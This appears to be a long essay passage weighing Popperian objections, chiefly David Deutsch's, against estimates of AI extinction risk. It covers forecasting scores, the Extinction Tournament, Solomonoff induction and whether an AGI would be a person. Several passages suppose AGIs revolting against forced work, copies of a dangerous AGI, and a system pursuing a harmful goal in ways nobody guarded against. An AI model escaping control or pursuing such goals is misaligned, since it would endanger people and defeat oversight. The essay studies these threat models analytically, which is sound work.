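Credences can be checked against events only in aggregate, not one at a time. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

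A related test is calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Shapira cited the prediction market Manifold, where about 68% of such events happened. The questions included wars and politics, for which no large body of statistics exists, so Shapira took the result as evidence that probabilities work even without such statistics.

Masrani and Chugg had several answers:

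- Calibration is easy on easy questions. Masrani could predict confidently that planes will be busy next Christmas.
- Masrani cited an analysis suggesting that good calibration might not extend beyond a year. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made forecasting tournaments famous, has warned against predictions more than ten years out.
- Chugg put the typical score of superforecasters, the people with the best records in such tournaments, at about 0.20, and said this amounted to being right 60% to 65% of the time. For a well-calibrated forecaster, that score is compatible with anything from 60% to 72%.

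When Masrani granted that forecasts can succeed within a year, Shapira said this was "almost conceding everything". Masrani replied that it was no concession, because Popperians had never claimed that nothing is predictable.

Chugg and Shapira then could not agree on what evidence should change anyone's mind. Chugg said that a steady rise in accuracy, to 75% or 85%, would come close to refuting the Popperian view. Shapira called this test unfair, because no method can be highly accurate about chaotic events, and proposed checking the calibration of confident forecasts instead. Chugg replied that such limits were why probability is a poor tool for the distant future. Both had a point, since calibration shows that forecasters know how much they know, but even perfectly calibrated forecasters may know very little.

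### Solomonoff induction

Masrani also asked where a Bayesian's hypotheses come from. Shapira's answer was Solomonoff induction, which Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* describes as predicting a sequence by Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised it in the 1960s. In outline, it works like this:

1. Treat every possible computer program that outputs predictions as a hypothesis.
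2. Give each program a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight.
3. As observations arrive, use Bayes' rule to shift weight toward the programs that predicted them.

No computer can carry this out in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish. Shapira compared it to a chess program that searches every possible line of play. Nobody could run that program either, but the idea was a first step toward machines that beat grandmasters.

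Chugg objected that people don't start with every hypothesis but think of new ones, and that the procedure doesn't explain how. Masrani admitted that Popperians can't explain it either, and said that explaining it would amount to solving AGI. He also argued that simplicity isn't enough, since homeopathy might fit into fewer bits than the periodic table. Shapira replied that simplicity should decide only between hypotheses that make the same predictions, and homeopathic remedies don't work.

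Shapira wins that exchange, but Solomonoff induction offers little help with p(doom). A program's length depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little when there is a lot of data, but it can still determine the answer for an unprecedented event. Near the end, Shapira proposed a compromise in which Solomonoff induction would be the ideal and Popper's method the best way for human brains to approach it. Masrani refused because Popper had built his philosophy on rejecting induction in every form.

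### Declining to give a number

Shapira still objected that the Popperians seemed to have a low estimate after all. Masrani had put AI doom in the same class as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. When asked whether humanity's next hundred years would be like crossing a solid bridge or a rickety one, he chose solid, but agreed that he would have answered differently during the Cuban missile crisis. A reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil similarly suspected that one of its articles argued that nobody knows the risk while implying that it is low.

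A danger isn't small just because its probability is uncertain or because someone refuses to put a number on it. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states the usual rule of safety engineering that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can ignore it. Applying this rule requires judging how likely the failure is, though not necessarily precisely.

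Chugg answered that people should argue about the danger itself. If one analyst puts the risk of nuclear war at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 50, each will ask why, and they will end up discussing arsenals and incentives. Chugg thinks the numbers add nothing to that discussion. This understates their value a little, because without them both analysts might have said "unlikely" and never noticed that they disagreed. But it is fair to ask anyone who quotes a p(doom) without the reasoning behind it to argue about the danger itself.

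### The Extinction Tournament

Masrani asked Shapira what forecasters say about doom, and suspected him of trusting them only when they agreed with him. Shapira replied that markets are unreliable on this question because winnings from a bet on doom would be hard to collect. The Doom Debates show notes link to sources for the claim that superforecasters put p(doom) below 1%.

The best-known figures come from a 2022 tournament, nicknamed the Extinction Tournament by Scott Alexander, that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading one another. At the end, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, a gap that the discussion had barely narrowed.

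In 2025 the Institute scored the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached it that July, giving superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.95 on that question and experts about 0.84. But across all the questions, neither group was clearly more accurate, and forecasters' short-run accuracy had no clear relationship to their estimates of long-run risk.

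These scores are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figure to the extent that it depended on their expecting slow progress. They don't show that 3% is right, because a forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI improves and right about whether people will keep control of it. Good scores would also have been limited evidence, because they would show skill at questions that resolve within a few years, and we would still need an argument that questions about extinction are similar.

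Even humanity's survival would be a poor test of the extinction forecasts. The superforecasters put the chance that people will still be here in 2101 at 99.62% (an extinction risk of 1 in 260), and the experts put it at 97% (1 in 33). By Bayes' rule, 78 years of survival would shift the odds toward the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

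## The case against pessimism

For Chipkin and Deutsch, pessimism is the belief that some problems are insoluble, so accepting the superforecasters' estimate of the extinction risk, or the experts' higher one, doesn't make someone a pessimist. A person who thinks a disaster is likely can still be an optimist if they think people could learn how to prevent it.

By this definition, even Yudkowsky is an optimist about making superintelligence safe. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build a superintelligence with the right goals in six months. He thinks the missing knowledge can be found, but expects people to build superintelligence first. The Popperians' disagreement with him is therefore about how fast people will learn and what they should do in the meantime.

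### The principle of optimism

Deutsch's principle that insufficient knowledge causes all evils rests on an argument about physics. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the laws of nature allow some physical change, but people could never bring it about, whatever they knew.
2. Their inability would then be a regularity in nature.
3. Regularities in nature have explanations, so this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one.
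4. The laws of nature would then forbid the change after all, which contradicts the first step.

Deutsch concludes that people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid, given the right knowledge. He includes moral and political knowledge, so the principle applies to ending tyranny as well as curing disease.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2022), in *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, asked what could falsify this theory. Deutsch answered that no experiment could, because it is philosophical. He defended it by criticizing the alternative, arguing that it is worthless to call a problem insoluble without explaining why. Anyone can do that, just as anyone can assert that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago. Mathematicians can explain some limits, since they can prove that certain propositions are undecidable.

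Deutsch argues that anything the laws of physics allow can be achieved with the right knowledge. This is a good reason not to give up on a problem, but it doesn't show how long a solution will take. A burglar trying to open a safe lacks only the combination, and no law of physics prevents him from guessing it, but the police may arrive first. Deutsch lets a deadline be part of the task, so deflecting an asteroid within a year is either forbidden by the laws of physics or achievable with the right knowledge. Even if it is achievable, people would still need to find that knowledge before the year ran out.

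Deutsch told Patel that an asteroid ten kilometers wide would once have ended humanity and would now just mean higher taxes. The only asteroid people have deliberately pushed off course was about 160 meters wide, and NASA hit it with a spacecraft in 2022. A ten-kilometer asteroid has about 240,000 times the volume. People might be able to deflect one with decades of warning, but probably not with six months.

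### Whether defenses keep up

In the same interview, Deutsch said he would never call it impossible for humanity to destroy itself, and that civilization could start declining tomorrow. But he thinks progress has made people safer and can keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. Deutsch replied that every white ball people draw reduces the number of black ones, because new knowledge helps them survive dangers that would once have destroyed them.

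The physicist Michael Nielsen gives reasons to doubt that this happens reliably. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which a hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because American scientists had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would be inert. Nielsen also argues that a deep understanding of nature always has both good and bad uses. In terms of Bostrom's urn, a beneficial discovery can add a black ball. For example, biologists who learn how a virus evades the immune system can design better gene therapies, but the same knowledge would help someone design a pandemic.

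Defense is also often slower and more expensive than attack. Anyone can light a match, but the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014, by one estimate Nielsen cites. That money pays for safer materials, building codes and alarms, which societies adopt only as fast as their institutions allow. Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of dangers without necessarily speeding up the response.

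Nielsen is not a pessimist by Deutsch's standard. He sees "hubris in pessimism" because pessimists assume that a problem has no solution if nobody can see one yet. But in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), he compares people who deny the risk from AI to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carry on as if nothing were wrong. He proposes "coceleration", or speeding up safety work along with capabilities work.

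A Deutschian can accept most of this, since knowledge of how to stay safe is knowledge too. In a 2023 conversation that Walker hosted, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch agreed with Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, that safety is mostly part of good engineering. Pinker's example was a bicycle tire, which isn't well designed if it keeps bursting. Nielsen agrees that this works when customers suffer the harm quickly and can see its cause, as with aircraft. It worked badly for asbestos and leaded gasoline, whose harms appeared slowly or fell on other people. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, with chlorofluorocarbons, which turned out to damage the ozone layer. Correcting that mistake took decades of research and an international treaty.

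The ozone case supports both sides. People found a solution, as Deutsch would expect, but only after the damage had begun. They could do so because they were still alive to study it. Deutsch made a similar assumption when he told Patel that even a deliberate nuclear war would leave survivors, who would resolve never to repeat it. AI doom would leave no survivors, or none with the power to act.

### The objection to precaution

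Yudkowsky and Soares would deal with the shortage of time by stopping the development of superintelligence. Deutsch objects to such policies in general. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls the precautionary principle, which he describes as avoiding everything not known to be safe, "blind pessimism". He argues that this principle is cautious only about new things. Ships that aren't trying to break records also sink, and people who stop innovating remain exposed to every danger they don't yet know how to handle. A society that had frozen its technology in 1900 would have no nuclear weapons, but also no antibiotics and no way to deflect an asteroid.

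In Walker's dialogue, Deutsch also raised a practical objection to a moratorium. The people most likely to ignore it are those who want a military advantage, so it could leave dangerous knowledge in the worst hands.

But Deutsch does not reject every pause. Patel asked him about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Deutsch preferred to talk about "scheduling", or deciding which knowledge to seek first, and said that research on laboratory security could come before the risky experiments. When Patel asked whether the experiments could be forbidden until laboratories were secure, Deutsch said that would be reasonable in principle, though he suspected that a general halt would be unnecessary and would impose the wrong criteria.

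This concession narrows the disagreement considerably. Halting one dangerous activity while research on its safety continues is a decision about timing, and whether AI needs such a halt depends on facts about AI. A halt could be a mistake even if safety research continued, because researchers learn a lot about controlling AI by experimenting on powerful models.

Safety research is harder to schedule when nobody knows what the technology will look like. In Walker's dialogue, Deutsch compared AGI safety research today to research on the safety of starships. He expected people to change their laws, including those on education, when they are on the brink of creating AGI. But in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he predicted that AGI would arrive in a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful.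 If so, people may not recognize the brink when they reach it, and safety research that waits until then may start too late.

### AGI as a person

Deutsch is less worried about this because of what he thinks an AGI would be. First, he argues that brains and computers can both run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory, which people can overcome by adding hardware. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think faster themselves. Second, he argues that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand, so no mind could have concepts permanently beyond them. He thinks an AGI would also be a universal explainer and therefore a person, with rights and the ability to change its mind.

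On this view, a program that creates explanations can't also be reliably obedient. Deutsch told Pinker that in 1900 nobody would have guessed that uranium could produce electricity. A machine built then to solve energy problems, and barred from ideas its makers hadn't approved, would never have invented nuclear power. He thought the same applied to values, because a creative system has to choose between conflicting goals and revise them. The most plausible route to AI catastrophe he could see was a slave revolt by AGIs that people had forced to work for them. He would instead bring AGIs into society as people and rely on the traditions of criticism that already restrain humans. In Walker's dialogue, he estimated that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society.

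Deutsch returned to the subject in a February 2026 interview, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*. The interviewer was puzzled by his belief that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans, and asked whether AGIs' values would converge with human values and whether AGIs present the same problem as teenagers. They also discussed the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

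Chipkin does not seem to have endorsed the premise that an AGI would be a person and no more dangerous than one. The premise fits the Conjecture Institute's interest in creating AGI, but it is logically independent of the principle of optimism.

Pinker objected that a system could be free to think of anything while its goals stayed fixed. It might search for a cure in unexpected ways without ever wanting independence. Deutsch replied that a system with fixed values would eventually reach a dead end. That may be true of a machine meant to make progress forever, but a machine could accomplish a lot, and do a lot of harm, before reaching one.

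A mind can be open to argument and still not be persuaded. Deutsch's figure of one in 100 million would mean about 80 dangerous people alive today. Each of them has one body and has to recruit helpers. But someone could copy a dangerous AGI as easily as any other program, so a single failure could produce thousands of identical minds that already agree with one another.

### Patel's and Häggström's replies

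In January 2022, two weeks before his interview with Deutsch came out, Patel published *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, which argues that the universal explainer theory can't account for differences in intelligence among humans or among animals. In the interview, he pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, except in cases of brain damage, they lacked knowledge and interest, not hardware. Hall, for example, would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to learn. Patel then cited studies in which identical twins raised apart had similar IQ scores. Deutsch answered that the cause might be something nobody had thought to measure, such as a trait that leads adults to treat both twins alike.

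That answer could be true, but it is easy to vary. Any correlation could have an unmeasured cause, and Deutsch didn't say what the cause was in this case. His reply about animals was better. Patel described a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. Deutsch said that the cat's genes could contain a very flexible program for moving through unfamiliar places, like the one that lets a wolf chase a rabbit through a forest it has never seen.

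The danger from AI doesn't depend much on who is right about this. In his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström grants the theory for the sake of argument. He objects that humans still have many weaknesses "here and now", so an army of robots could defeat them even if humans could in principle understand everything the robots understood. Häggström (2022) repeated the point in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, a blog post about a talk by the computer scientist. He wrote that by Deutsch's reasoning he could not possibly lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, because he is a universal explainer.

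An anonymous commenter objected that Deutsch had never argued that robots couldn't wipe out humanity. The objection is fair, since the passage Häggström criticizes denies that there can be a superhuman *mind*, and Deutsch accepts that people can destroy themselves. But Häggström's example does show that equality in principle doesn't guarantee safety in practice. Deutsch's answer is that people would add the same hardware to their own brains, which assumes that someone will have invented a way to do it by then. A Popperian blog quoted in the same discussion estimates that an AGI with a thousand times the computing power of a brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. Although the blog offers this as reassurance, a thousand people who never sleep and all want the same thing could be formidable.

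A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argued that if better hardware were gradually added to their brain, their future self might understand anything but still couldn't explain it to their present self, just as they couldn't explain advanced mathematics to a kindergartner. Deutsch's claim is about what people could eventually understand, whereas safety depends on what they can understand when the machine arrives.

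Häggström also rejected the charge that giving an AGI human values would enslave it, because the same reasoning would condemn parents who raise children to share their values. Popperians are unusually willing to accept part of that conclusion. Deutsch co-founded Taking Children Seriously, a movement against coercing children, and *The Sovereign Child*, to which Chipkin contributed, applies similar ideas. Popperians would say that parents and programmers should persuade rather than compel. But an AGI, unlike a child, might not start out weaker than the people trying to persuade it.

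### AI proofs and the creation of explanations

For Deutsch, an AGI would be a person, and any lesser AI is a tool. He told Patel that most economic value comes from new ideas, such as the idea that people would want a smartphone, and that "An AGI could have that idea, but no AI could." In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he rejects the view that an AGI would be a smarter chatbot. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* applies this distinction to language models, which it describes as remixing their training data, whereas people invent explanations.

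The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a serious test of this claim. The conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles made of many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The conjecture implies that for many practical optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard.

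On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of a conjecture, along with a computer-checkable version. Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI only remixes earlier work. Mathematicians' proofs also build on earlier work, so if "remixing" includes a new construction that experts had failed to find for more than twenty years, it includes most human mathematics too.

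Neither Deutsch nor Chipkin seems to have responded to the proof, but a Deutschian could answer that it is new knowledge without being an explanation. Deutsch holds that biological evolution creates knowledge, such as the design of an eye, without understanding anything. Mathematics suits blind trial and error unusually well because a computer can check each attempt. But a new construction in a proof usually shows why the theorem is true, and its details are hard to change without breaking the argument, which is close to what Deutsch means by a good explanation. A Deutschian who denies that this one explains anything needs a reason other than that an AI produced it. In *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, the blogger sweetlyrational accuses Hall of making the claim about explanatory creativity unfalsifiable. The best reply would be to name in advance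 an achievement that would count against the claim.

A better answer is that finding a proof is different from choosing a problem. Khot saw that the question was worth asking, and other people spent two decades working out why the answer mattered. For Deutsch, a person has problems of their own, and can decide that a goal is mistaken and drop it. The proof isn't evidence that an AI can do this. Finding a long proof does require choosing smaller problems, such as which intermediate result to try next, but those choices all serve a goal that somebody else set.

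This answer keeps Deutsch's distinction between persons and AI, but weakens the reassurance he draws from it. He expects a person to be open to argument and a tool to be limited by its maker's ideas. Neither restraint would apply to a system that invents new methods for goals it never questions. If someone gave it a harmful goal, or training produced one by accident, it could pursue that goal in ways nobody had thought to guard against, and arguing with it would be pointless.
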